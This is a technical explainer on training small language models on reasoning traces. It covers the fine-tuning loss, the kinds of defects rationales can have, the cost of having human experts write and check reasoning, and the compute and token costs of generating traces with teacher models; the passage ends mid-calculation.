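# Quality and Cost of Written Reasoning as Training Data for Smaller Language Models

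## How a small model is trained on written reasoning

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, can be short words, parts of longer words, numbers or punctuation marks. The program writes by picking one token after another according to these probabilities. Large models usually do better on hard mathematics or programming questions when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Small models are much cheaper to run, but without specific training they tend to reason badly in writing.

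The usual method is to train the small model to reproduce worked solutions to a set of questions. The written reasoning that accompanies each answer is called a *rationale*. People wrote the early rationales, but now a larger model, the *teacher*, usually writes them for the small model, the *student*. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called *distillation*. When the teacher is a reasoning model, its rationale is called a *reasoning trace*, which often runs to thousands of tokens and includes false starts and corrections.

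Rationales are expensive to write and even harder to check, and many reach the right answer despite a wrong or missing step. How much a bad intermediate step matters depends on how the training procedure uses it.

### The training loss

The procedure is *supervised fine-tuning*: further training of an existing model to predict, token by token, the text of given examples. Take the question "What is 47 × 6?" and this rationale:

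> 40 × 6 = 240. 7 × 6 = 42. 240 + 42 = 282. The answer is 282.

At each position the student receives the question and all the tokens of the solution so far, and it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training software looks up the probability *p* that the student gave to the token actually printed there, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results with the sign reversed:

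> loss = − Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token of the rationale and the answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the loss in this form in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. An optimiser then slightly adjusts the student's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next examples. The sum normally excludes the question's tokens, which is the default for question-and-solution pairs in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of a widely used training library. Some researchers also divide the sum by the length of the solution, as in *LARK* (2026), a paper on choosing which traces to train on. One wrong token then counts for much less in a 5,000-token trace than in a 25-token solution.

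For example, suppose that after "40 × 6 =" the student gives 240 a probability of 0.9 and 250 a probability of 0.02. (Many real models would split each number into digits, but that doesn't matter much here.) This position adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss if the training text reads 240, and −log 0.02, or about 3.9, if it mistakenly reads 250.

The corrections also differ. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. Differentiating the loss shows that training raises the printed token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p* and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If the text contains 240, the upward push on 240 is 0.1. If it contains 250, the push is 0.98 upward on 250 and 0.9 downward on 240. The wrong number gets a push almost ten times as strong as the right number would have, because the student gave it a low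 probability. One example changes a model very little, and thousands of correct multiplications elsewhere in the data push the other way. But the loss doesn't depend on whether a token is correct, so training pushes the model to imitate errors too.

Yu and colleagues are more hopeful about long rationales. They write that training on them "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures", but their formula doesn't imply this. A student can lower the loss by learning to multiply, which lets it predict 240 well, but also by memorising the solutions or learning how solutions of this type usually look. Only experiments can show which of these a given student does.

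The loss is also very uneven across tokens. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measured it on long traces from two teachers. Routine calculation such as "3 + 2 = 5" had low loss, and the high losses fell mostly on words that turn the reasoning in a new direction. A student that can already add therefore learns little from a correct sum, but an incorrect one should produce a high loss.

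During training, the student predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the given text, even where it would have written something else. This is called *teacher forcing*, an older term that does not refer to the larger model. In use, the student has to continue from its own tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) counts this mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias, among the standing weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning. A student trained only on flawless solutions has had no practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

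### From hand-written steps to reasoning traces

By 2021 a few groups had fine-tuned models on reasoning steps written by people. Then, in 2022, researchers found that very large models would reason in steps if the prompt contained a few worked examples, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It did not work for small models. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) noted in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* that it even lowered accuracy in models below about 10 billion parameters. In December 2022 they and a second group proposed much the same solution, fine-tuning the small model on reasoning written by the large one.

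Magister and colleagues used Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, as the main teacher and T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters as students. They gave the teacher the correct answer along with each question, and then threw away every rationale that still ended on a different one. This last step, keeping a rationale only if its answer matches the known answer, is the *final-answer filter*, and it has been part of most such work since. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 5,337 of 6,725 rationales survived. The largest student's accuracy was 8.11% after training on answers alone and 21.99% after training on PaLM's rationales. The human-written steps that come with GSM8K gave 19.94%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for factual knowledge, the order was different: 71.98% with human-written steps, 68.12% with answers alone and 67.15% with PaLM's rationales.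 (The paper's running text credits the 71.98% to the teacher's rationales, but its results table assigns it to the human ones.)

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, prompted a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 teacher to think step by step without showing it the answer. They kept the rationales that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on them. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest student scored 5% when only prompted to reason, 15% after training on answers alone and 33% after training on rationales. Training on 64 sampled rationales per question raised this to 53%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, however, the same student scored lower after training on rationales (57%) than after training on answers alone (76%).

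Two papers from 2023 made the idea popular. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, published in May, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 student with 770 million parameters on the answer and the rationale as separate tasks, and reported that it beat a prompted PaLM on one benchmark. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, published in June, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) sampled 30 rationales per question for students of at most 1.3 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, a student trained on one rationale per question scored 50.0%, worse than the 60.2% from training on answers alone. Training on 30 rationales per question raised the score to 67.0%.

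In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model and six students distilled from it, built on the open Qwen and Llama models and ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the students were trained only by supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces. DeepSeek sampled several traces per question and kept only those it judged correct. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens in total. The 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for correct answers. All of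 these models are now obsolete, as is the scale of the data.

DeepSeek preferred traces to solutions written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human solutions often leave out the moments where the writer checks a result or reconsiders a plan, and that those moments are useful to imitate.

*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this recipe as still the standard pipeline, and adds that students also copy the teacher's needless length. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) reports that attempts to replace the written steps with internal vectors still do worse than plain fine-tuning on question, rationale and answer. Its own modification of the recipe adds 2.1 to 4.1 points on GSM8K across seven models.

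### One multiplication, damaged six ways

A rationale can be wrong in several different ways, and even the short solution for 47 × 6 can illustrate them.

| Kind of defect | The rationale as written | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 6 = 240. 7 × 6 = 42. 240 + 42 = 282. | 282 |
| Local error | 40 × 6 = **250**. 7 × 6 = 42. 240 + 42 = 282. | 282 |
| Propagated error | 40 × 6 = **250**. 7 × 6 = 42. **250** + 42 = **292**. | 292 |
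| Errors that cancel | 40 × 6 = **250**. 7 × 6 = **32**. 250 + 32 = 282. | 282 |
| Omitted line | 40 × 6 = 240. 240 + 42 = 282. | 282 |
| Made up after seeing the answer | 47 × 6 is a little less than 50 × 6 = 300, so it is 282. | 282 |
| Solution of another problem | 30 × 8 = 240. 5 × 8 = 40. 240 + 40 = 280. | 280 |

A *local error* is a wrong step that later steps ignore. In this example, the first line gives a product as 250, but the last line uses the correct value, 240, and the result is right. The example trains the student on a false product. It also gives the student practice in writing steps that do not depend on each other, because the student has to disregard the 250 to predict the 240.

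With a *propagated error*, the later steps use the wrong result and become wrong too. This makes the example more consistent than one where the error stays in a single step. "250 + 42 = 292" follows correctly from the line before it, and the loss always takes the earlier tokens as given, so the model learns false arithmetic only from the first line. Havrilla and Iyer's noise experiments depend on this difference between errors that stay in one step and errors that spread. The final-answer filter removes the example because its answer is 292 instead of 282.

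A solution with two *errors that cancel* passes the same filter. Both products are wrong but their sum is correct, so checking the answer doesn't reveal the errors. A student model would probably learn no more from such an example than from the answer alone.

The version with an *omitted line* contains no false statements, but 42 appears without the step that produces it. A student model that reliably knows 7 × 6 loses nothing, but a weaker one needed that step and now has to produce 42 without working it out. Whether an omission is a defect therefore depends partly on the student.

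Researchers can give the teacher model the answer and ask it to reason toward it, which produces an *answer-shown rationale*. Such a rationale can consist of true statements and still prove nothing. For example, 47 × 6 is a little below 300, but that fact supports 284 just as well as the correct answer, 282. Some answer-shown rationales do contain sound reasoning. When Magister and colleagues added the answers to PaLM's prompts, the share of GSM8K rationales that ended on the right answer rose from 59.98% to 79.37%. They compared a subset of the rationales written with and without the answer, and concluded that most of the gain came from fixing a wrong or missing step rather than from copying the answer onto the end of the same faulty reasoning. They give no counts, so it is unclear how many of the added rationales were sound.

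The last row pairs the problem 47 × 6 with the solution to a different problem, 35 × 8. Every line of the rationale is true, so a reader who saw only the rationale would find no error. If somebody also adds 282, the correct answer to 47 × 6, to the end, the example passes the final-answer filter.

Long traces blur these categories somewhat. A reasoning model might write "40 × 6 = 250. Wait, 4 × 6 is 24, so that is 240", and continue correctly from there. The trace contains a false statement, but as a whole it shows the model catching its mistake. Next-token training "applies equal weight to every token", as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* notes, so the student is trained to produce the mistake as well as the correction.

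### Right answers and valid reasoning

Training on rationales can change both a student's answer accuracy, which is the share of test questions on which its final answer is correct, and the validity of the reasoning it writes. A *valid trace* is one in which every step follows from the problem and earlier steps, regardless of the final answer. Software can measure accuracy by comparing two strings, but a person or another model has to read the steps to judge validity. Most papers report only accuracy.

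Final-answer accuracy doesn't always reflect the quality of a student model's reasoning. A student that writes 250 + 32 = 282 is marked correct even though two of its three lines are false, while a student that sets up a problem properly but makes one arithmetic error is marked wrong. The second case was common in the early work. Magister and colleagues ran their students' solutions through an external calculator that corrected each sum and carried the corrected number forward, so that "5 + 5 = 11. 11 * 2 = 22" came out as 20. This raised the largest student's accuracy on GSM8K from 21.99% to 38.21%, which means that on about one problem in six, the plan was good enough to reach the answer but the student got the arithmetic wrong.

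Li and colleagues removed the final answers and asked crowdworkers which of two rationales was more coherent, more fluent and more likely to lead to a correct answer. The crowdworkers preferred the distilled student's rationales to those it wrote before distillation in 59% of 900 comparisons, and in 61% of the cases where both answers had been correct, so training had changed more than the answers. They preferred the student's rationales to those of a GPT-3 model about a hundred times its size in 47% of comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, although the larger model's answers were still more accurate in most cases. The crowdworkers judged only which rationale looked better, and nobody checked the steps one by one. Li and colleagues saw many rationales that looked promising until the last few tokens, where the student gave the wrong answer.

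## What it costs to have people write the reasoning

For each human-written rationale, a project has to find someone who can solve the problem and pay them to write out the full solution. A second person usually solves the problem again to confirm the answer, and more careful projects also have someone read the steps. The best-documented examples are datasets that researchers built between 2018 and 2023, when models were much weaker. The researchers describe quality control in some detail but say little about pay.

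### Finding a solver and getting every step on paper

People who can write solutions to easy problems are not hard to find. GSM8K is a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve. To make it, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired freelancers on Upwork to write the first thousand problems and solutions, then used Surge AI, a data-labelling company, for the rest (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*).

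Fewer people can write solutions to competition mathematics problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) did not commission any solutions, because its 12,500 problems come from American school competitions whose followers had already written them. To see how hard the problems were, the researchers gave 20 of them to each of six university students, with an hour and no calculator. They could not use ordinary crowdworkers because the problems demand a strong background and a lot of time. A computer science doctoral student who does not much like mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The medallist's two errors were slips of arithmetic, so even a writer of that standard would need a checker.

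The writer also has to include steps that an expert normally skips but a weak student may need. Cobbe and colleagues told their contractors to be as descriptive as possible. Workers paid by the piece have a reason to write less.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected the explanations in *e-SNLI* from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers saw two sentences, were told whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained why, so these were answer-shown rationales written by people. Software rejected explanations of fewer than three tokens and copies of the original sentences. It also made workers highlight the important words and reuse at least half of them. However, 11% of the explanations closely matched an empty template, such as "just because" one sentence "doesn't mean" the other, and the researchers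 had to collect those again. They graded 1,000 explanations by hand and put the error rate at 9.62% overall, and at 19.55% where the first sentence implied the second. A full explanation in those cases has to justify every new part of the second sentence, but workers often justified only one.

(The paper gives an average of 860 explanations for each of its 6,325 workers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a later thesis on the same dataset, gives 86. The lower number must be right, since 860 each would come to about 5.4 million explanations for 570,000 pairs of sentences.)

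Lighter checks gave worse results. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) introduced CoS-E, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA questions. One worker wrote each explanation, in at least four words, and software screened out obvious templates. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that some of these explanations were off-topic, and that raters slightly preferred rationales the researchers had constructed. The rationales in ECQA, a newer set, are more thorough. They add background knowledge and explain why each option is right or wrong.

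*COPA-SSE* (2022), which describes another set of commonsense explanations, does report its prices. Workers earned 30 cents for writing an explanation and 30 cents for rating six. When too few of a question's explanations scored 3.5 stars or more, the researchers paid their better workers 40 cents for each new one. The whole set cost $8,651.16, including Mechanical Turk's fees. The explanations are short and cover everyday situations, so these prices are a poor guide to the price of a mathematical derivation.

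### Why steps cost more to check than answers

Cobbe and colleagues had a second worker, who had not written the problem, solve each GSM8K problem again. They compared the two final answers and fixed or discarded problems where the answers differed. In a second round on a smaller sample, the answers still differed on 1.7% of problems. The researchers estimate that this is the share with serious errors or ambiguities, and add that subtler errors may be more common. Because they compared only final answers, this check could not detect faulty steps that still led to the right answer.

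Skipping such checks can mean discarding much of the data later. Users found the rationales in AQuA-RAT, an older set of 100,000 mathematics problems, noisy and incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues report that cleaning the set cut it to roughly a third of its size, and that the formulas for 27% of the remaining problems still did not match the answers.

Re-solving a problem takes about as much labour as solving it, but software can then compare the answers at almost no cost and reuse the confirmed answer to test any number of other solutions. The steps, however, have to be checked separately for each solution. A problem usually has many correct solutions, so a sound step may not match anything in a reference text, and the checker has to follow the argument line by line. The checker can stop at the first mistake but has to read a correct solution to the end.

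Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built the largest early project of this kind, PRM800K, at OpenAI and described it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. To train a reward model, which scores reasoning, they had people label the steps of GPT-4-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were valid but did not advance the solution, among other doubtful cases. The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, or nearly eleven per solution. Checking only the final answer would have required one automatic comparison per solution.

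The labellers also needed supervision. The researchers gave them the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them toward one method. Before the main phase, each labeller had to work through 30 test questions and match the researchers' judgements at least 75% of the time. That threshold is fairly low for labels that will be treated as correct, which suggests that the judgement is hard. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds and removed labellers whose work got worse. They also removed the test items and the tasks that labellers could not complete, which cut roughly a quarter of the labels and left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

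At first the labellers could also write a step themselves if all of the model's suggestions were bad. Lightman and colleagues dropped this option because the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress, or kept going wrong and needed constant human correction. In the main phase people only judged finished solutions, stopping at the first bad step. Even this cost too much for the researchers to compare different ways of collecting labels at full scale, so they used their trained reward model in place of the labellers for those experiments.

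Judges also disagree more about reasoning than about answers. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports an audit of step labels that one model produced for models that answer questions by searching documents. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer and only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. The reasoning labels recorded whether a step added useful new information, which is vaguer than whether a multiplication is correct, so agreement on mathematics is probably better. But many projects want to know whether a step is useful as well as true, and they then have to pay for more checkers per step.

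### What experts earn in 2025 and 2026

Current models solve GSM8K-style problems without help, and AI companies now mostly look for specialists. Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* gives pay rates from late 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats newer rates from Bloomberg. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* is a job board's own count of advertisements up to 4 December 2026.

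| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 (median) | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Law, on the platform Mercor | $90–120 | late 2025 | Fast Company Middle East |
| Civil rights law | up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
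| General practice in Ireland, on Mercor | $160–185 | late 2025 | Fast Company Middle East |

These prices are for an hour of an expert's time, which may be spent writing solutions, grading a model's answers or preparing marking schemes. Rates also vary widely between platforms. For mathematics and science, Invisible advertises a median of $37 and AfterQuery $114. Mercor told Fast Company that it paid its experts more than $85 an hour on average. A year later the average was $110, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, a brief second-hand summary. Either rates have risen or Mercor's mix of work has shifted toward higher-paid fields.

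Workers can earn much less than the advertised rate. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the pseudonymous research engineer circe describes a friend who did mathematics tasks for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, while at university. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25. If both kinds of task take equally long, the average is $37.50. Onboarding took two unpaid hours. The friend also earned nothing for a question that the model solved too quickly, so an hour's work could go unpaid.

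### An estimate for 17,000 rationales

*Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, published in The Information, gives the clearest public figures for both time and pay. OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, which took about two hours each on average. The pay and time figures come from one person involved in the project. In one question printed in the article, biologists had to compare laboratory methods for testing how variants in regulatory DNA affect gene expression, and recommend one for a budget under $50,000.

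At those rates the writing alone costs:

> 2 hours × $100 = $200 per rationale
>
> 17,000 rationales × $200 = $3.4 million

Having people write 17,000 reasoning traces would take 34,000 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work for each of 300 people. That set would still be small compared with the roughly 600,000 traces that DeepSeek used to train its student models. Matching that number would cost $120 million.

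The $200 covers only the writer's time. A reviewer who spends the same two hours at half the writer's rate, as on Outlier, adds $100 per rationale, for a total of $5.1 million for 17,000 rationales. If a second expert instead solves each problem again at full pay, the total is $6.8 million. Some finished work will also be unusable. If a project discards a quarter of it after paying both experts, each remaining rationale costs about $533, and a full set of 17,000 costs about $9.1 million. The one-quarter figure is an assumption based on the share of labels that PRM800K lost.

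The estimate also omits the contractor's mark-up. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit and vet the experts, run the software and charge the AI company more than they pay the experts, but none of these reports gives the mark-up. Fast Company reports that AI companies often order data from several suppliers and compare it, so they may pay for similar work more than once.

For easier problems, $200 is far too high an estimate. If a school-level solution takes 20 minutes to write and the writer earns the median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science, it costs $30, and 17,000 solutions cost $510,000. OpenAI's biologists were writing comparisons and recommendations, which may take more or less time than a step-by-step derivation. The $200 is best treated as a rough price for the writer's labour on one specialist question.

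### Why medicine costs more, and what people can add

In medicine, both the writer and the checker are expensive. At Mercor's rates for Irish general practitioners, two hours of writing cost $320 to $370, and an equally long check by a second doctor doubles that. Some health work pays less. AITraining.jobs lists median rates for medicine and nursing from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI.

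Medical answers are also harder to check automatically. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works for Mercor, told Fast Company that she gives models puzzling cases from her practice, in which the patient does not match the textbook description, and looks for where the models fail. She then writes the ideal response, noting, for instance, that she "would have ranked this differential diagnosis higher". A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Two competent doctors can rank the same list differently, so software cannot simply compare it with an answer key, and a second doctor has to weigh the reasons.

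Writers are also harder to find in narrow specialities. In August 2024 the head of CareYaya, a company building a training tool for people who care for dementia patients, said its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists, dementia experts and experienced caregivers (Goldman, 2024, *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*). CareYaya was trying to save money by using healthcare students and college professors instead.

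A person can most clearly improve on a teacher model where the model gets stuck or is confidently wrong. The Outlier tasks that circe describes were built around such points. The worker supplied a question and its final answer, and the model tried to write reasoning that led to that answer. The worker marked the first wrong line and rewrote it, and the model continued from there. A sound trace usually took up to three or four corrections. Because the model was shown the answer, it could make up an argument to fit, and the worker's reading was the main protection against this. The worker wrote only a few lines of each trace, so this method should be much cheaper than having someone write the whole solution.

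Experts like Chiao can also contribute unpublished cases and their own judgement of them. People disagree about how long AI companies will need to pay for this. circe calls data labelling "work that eats itself", because a model that has learned a skill from people can then produce examples of it far more cheaply. Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, told Fast Company that models will always need people to steer them, though Surge AI sells that labour. For ordinary mathematics problems, the case for human writers is already weak, because student models often learn less from human rationales than from a model's.

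## What it costs to have a larger model write the reasoning

DeepSeek spent about $10,000 making the 800,000 examples it used to train its student models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the work took 5,000 hours of H800 GPU time, which the company values at $2 an hour. Some of the 200,000 examples that weren't reasoning traces came from an older dataset, so each new example probably cost between one and two cents. Paying human experts to write the reasoning traces alone would have cost about $120 million.

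Other projects have paid several times as much per trace as DeepSeek did, mostly because of how they ran the teacher model and how many traces they threw away.

### What goes into the bill

Researchers usually have the teacher write more than one trace per question, since a model that fails once may succeed on another try. The cost of each question that ends up in the training set is then:

> cost per usable question = samples per question × (tokens per trace × price per token + cost of checking a trace) ÷ share of questions with at least one trace kept

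Multiplying this by the number of usable questions and adding the cost of training the student gives the whole bill.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) provides figures for most of these terms. DeepSeek had not published its traces, so Hugging Face set out to recreate the mathematical ones by running R1 on its own H100 GPUs. R1 wrote two traces for each of 400,000 problems, and at least one trace reached the right answer for 55% of them. The best setup produced 25 traces per GPU per hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, each trace costs 8 cents. With two traces per problem and 55% of problems usable, that comes to 29 cents per usable problem, or $64,000 for the final 220,000 problems. The actual cost was higher because an earlier setup produced only 15 traces per GPU per hour.

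Hard questions need longer traces and produce more failures. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), a large Qwen model answered questions from a dozen sources. It was right on 99.0% of the arithmetic problems in MultiArith, with traces averaging 1,750 characters, and on 68.2% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, with traces averaging 18,734 characters. If its wrong traces were about as long as its right ones, the model had to write over 15 times as much text for each correct GPQA trace as for each correct MultiArith trace, counting failed attempts. Hugging Face found that a quarter of its problems needed more than 8,000 tokens, and that most of those used up the full 16,000 it allowed. A trace that hits the limit before reaching an answer uses the maximum number of tokens and is worthless for training.

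### Counting operations instead of dollars

Prices per token change often, so researchers also estimate costs in FLOPs, the additions and multiplications that a computer has to perform. Two approximations cover most of the work:

> generation ≈ 2 × teacher parameters × tokens
>
> training ≈ 6 × student parameters × tokens

To process one token, a model does about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training does this too, then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the token.

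In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) used these formulas to estimate the compute needed to distill an 8-billion-parameter student from a version of R1. They assumed that each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had 750 tokens, and multiplied the resulting 600 million tokens by all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters. They also assumed that an H100, which can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second at its peak, would achieve 38% of that, a figure reported for training Meta's Llama 3.1. The total came to 622 GPU-hours, 97% of them for the teacher.

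Two of these inputs are far off. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active, so the estimate overstates the arithmetic per token by a factor of about eighteen. But DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and the mathematical ones 6,094, far more than the 750 assumed in the estimate. DeepSeek also trained its students for two or three epochs (passes through the data), while Wani and colleagues assumed one.

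| | Wani and colleagues | Corrected, one epoch | Corrected, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the dataset | 0.6 billion | 4.31 billion | 4.31 billion |
| Teacher parameters used per token | 685 billion | 37 billion | 37 billion |
| Generation, H100-hours | 601 | 233 | 233 |
| Student training, H100-hours | 21 | 151 | 454 |
| Total | 622 | 384 | 687 |
| Student's share | 3% | 39% | 66% |

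The errors roughly cancel in the total, which stays within a factor of two, but the student's share changes greatly. On the corrected numbers, one epoch of student training takes about two-thirds as much arithmetic as generating the data, and three epochs take about twice as much. The correction is still rough because Wani and colleagues' student learned from R1-0528, a later version of the teacher, but they took the number of examples from the original R1. The table also omits the traces that DeepSeek generated and discarded.

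Wani and colleagues conclude that distillation is over 2,000 times as efficient as training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, which they put at 1.26 million GPU-hours. This comparison is misleading because their student started as Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained from scratch. Distillation adds a few hundred GPU-hours to that earlier training rather than replacing it.

### Why generation uses hardware badly

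The table's most important assumption is that a GPU is equally efficient at generating text and at training on it. During training, the whole text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens at once. During generation, the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token, so it spends most of its time waiting for them.

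*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 gigabytes. An A100, an older GPU, reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second from memory, so it can read the model 14 times a second, writing one token each time. The arithmetic for those tokens uses only 0.6% of the chip's computing capacity. Generating many traces at once uses more of that capacity, because each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But the GPU must also store intermediate results for every earlier token in each trace, and long reasoning traces soon fill its memory. Hugging Face had to spread R1 over 32 GPUs to avoid this.

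Griot and colleagues measured both stages on H100s. Their teacher, which has 397 billion parameters of which 17 billion are active, took about 348 GPU-hours to answer 345,383 questions, and they kept the 283,335 correct traces. Training a 9-billion-parameter student for one pass over those traces, which total 635 million tokens, took 26.7 GPU-hours. By the formulas, writing the kept traces should have needed only about 0.6 times as much arithmetic as training the student, but the teacher's run took 13 times as many GPU-hours. Failed attempts explain some of the gap, but the arithmetic for the kept traces also used only about 2% of the GPUs' peak capacity, while student training reached about 36%, close to the 38% that Wani and colleagues assumed for both stages.

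DeepSeek's own figures fit this pattern. It spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating the data, 21 times the 233 hours in the table, although part of the difference must again come from discarded traces. If generation takes 5,000 hours, training an 8-billion-parameter student for three epochs takes about 8% of the total GPU-hours. Wani and colleagues were therefore right that the teacher accounts for most of the compute for a single small student, but the reason is slow generation rather than the teacher's total size.

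However, one dataset can be used to train many students. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) divides the compute used to generate the traces by the number of training runs that use them. By the same formula as before, training DeepSeek's six students, which have about 132 billion parameters in total, would take 5,000 to 7,500 GPU-hours, at least as many as making the data. The compute can be shared this way only when the set of traces is fixed. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student writes during training, so the teacher has to be run again in every training run. In the two setups in *Rethinking Self-Distillation*, a version with several teachers took 14.8 and 23.1 times as many GPU-hours as supervised fine-tuning.

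### What a token costs

Because memory is the bottleneck, the price of a token depends heavily on how many traces the GPUs write at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports tests from February 2026 in which serving R1 cost $2.81 per million tokens when each user received 30 tokens per second, and $12.64 at 100 tokens per second. Nobody sits waiting for a training trace, so a distillation project can accept a slow speed per trace and run the GPUs as full as possible. At the highest throughput in these tests, 1,376 tokens per second per GPU, the same rental price works out at about $0.24 per million. Newer hardware helps as well. At 50 tokens per second per user, the cost was $4.38 on H100s but only $0.34 on H200s, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*. (These figures count the tokens of the prompt along with those of the response, and the tests used prompts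 eight times as long as the responses. Distillation has short prompts and long responses, so its real cost per token would be higher.)

Software makes a similar difference. The SGLang Team develops a program for running language models. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes spreading DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, over 96 GPUs and separating the reading of prompts from the writing of responses. Each group of eight H100s generated 22,282 tokens per second, about five times as many as with a standard setup. If Hugging Face's traces were as long as DeepSeek's mathematical traces, its 25 traces per GPU per hour come to about 340 tokens per second for eight GPUs. The tests are too different to compare strictly, and long traces would slow down the SGLang Team's system, but a large part of Hugging Face's 8 cents per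 trace evidently paid for idle hardware.

The SGLang Team put its own cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged at the time for its chat model. That puts DeepSeek's price at about $1 per million, so a 6,000-token trace would cost 0.6 cents. Providers charge much more for their strongest closed models, but even at $50 per million the trace would cost 30 cents, 1% of the $30 it costs to have a person write a school-level solution.

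### Sky-T1's $450 and a faulty checker

In January 2025 NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained for less than $450. The figure became a popular example of how cheap distillation is. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, it is the price of renting eight H100s for the final training run, which took 19 hours and covered three epochs on 17,000 examples.

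The $450 does not cover generating the traces with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, or rewriting them in a tidier format with GPT-4o-mini. It also excludes unsuccessful runs. NovaSky first trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and saw little improvement. It then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. When it added programming problems, the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 43.3% to 36.7%, and NovaSky changed the mixture until the score recovered. Such trial and error can cost far more than the final run. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) used about 3,800 GPU-hours to train, evaluate and develop its student models.

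Two weeks after NovaSky, the company Bespoke Labs repeated the recipe with R1 as the teacher and again ended up with 17,000 examples. NovaSky's program for checking mathematical solutions used text patterns to find the answer in each one and an algebra package to compare it with the known answer. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* reports that the program often failed to find the answer in correct solutions and discarded them. When Bespoke Labs used GPT-4o-mini for the check instead, the share of mathematical solutions the company kept rose from 25% to 73%.

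The effect on the bill follows from the formula. Suppose that all 17,000 examples were mathematical, with 6,094 tokens each, and that the teacher cost $1 per million tokens:

> 17,000 × 6,094 tokens = 104 million tokens, or $104
>
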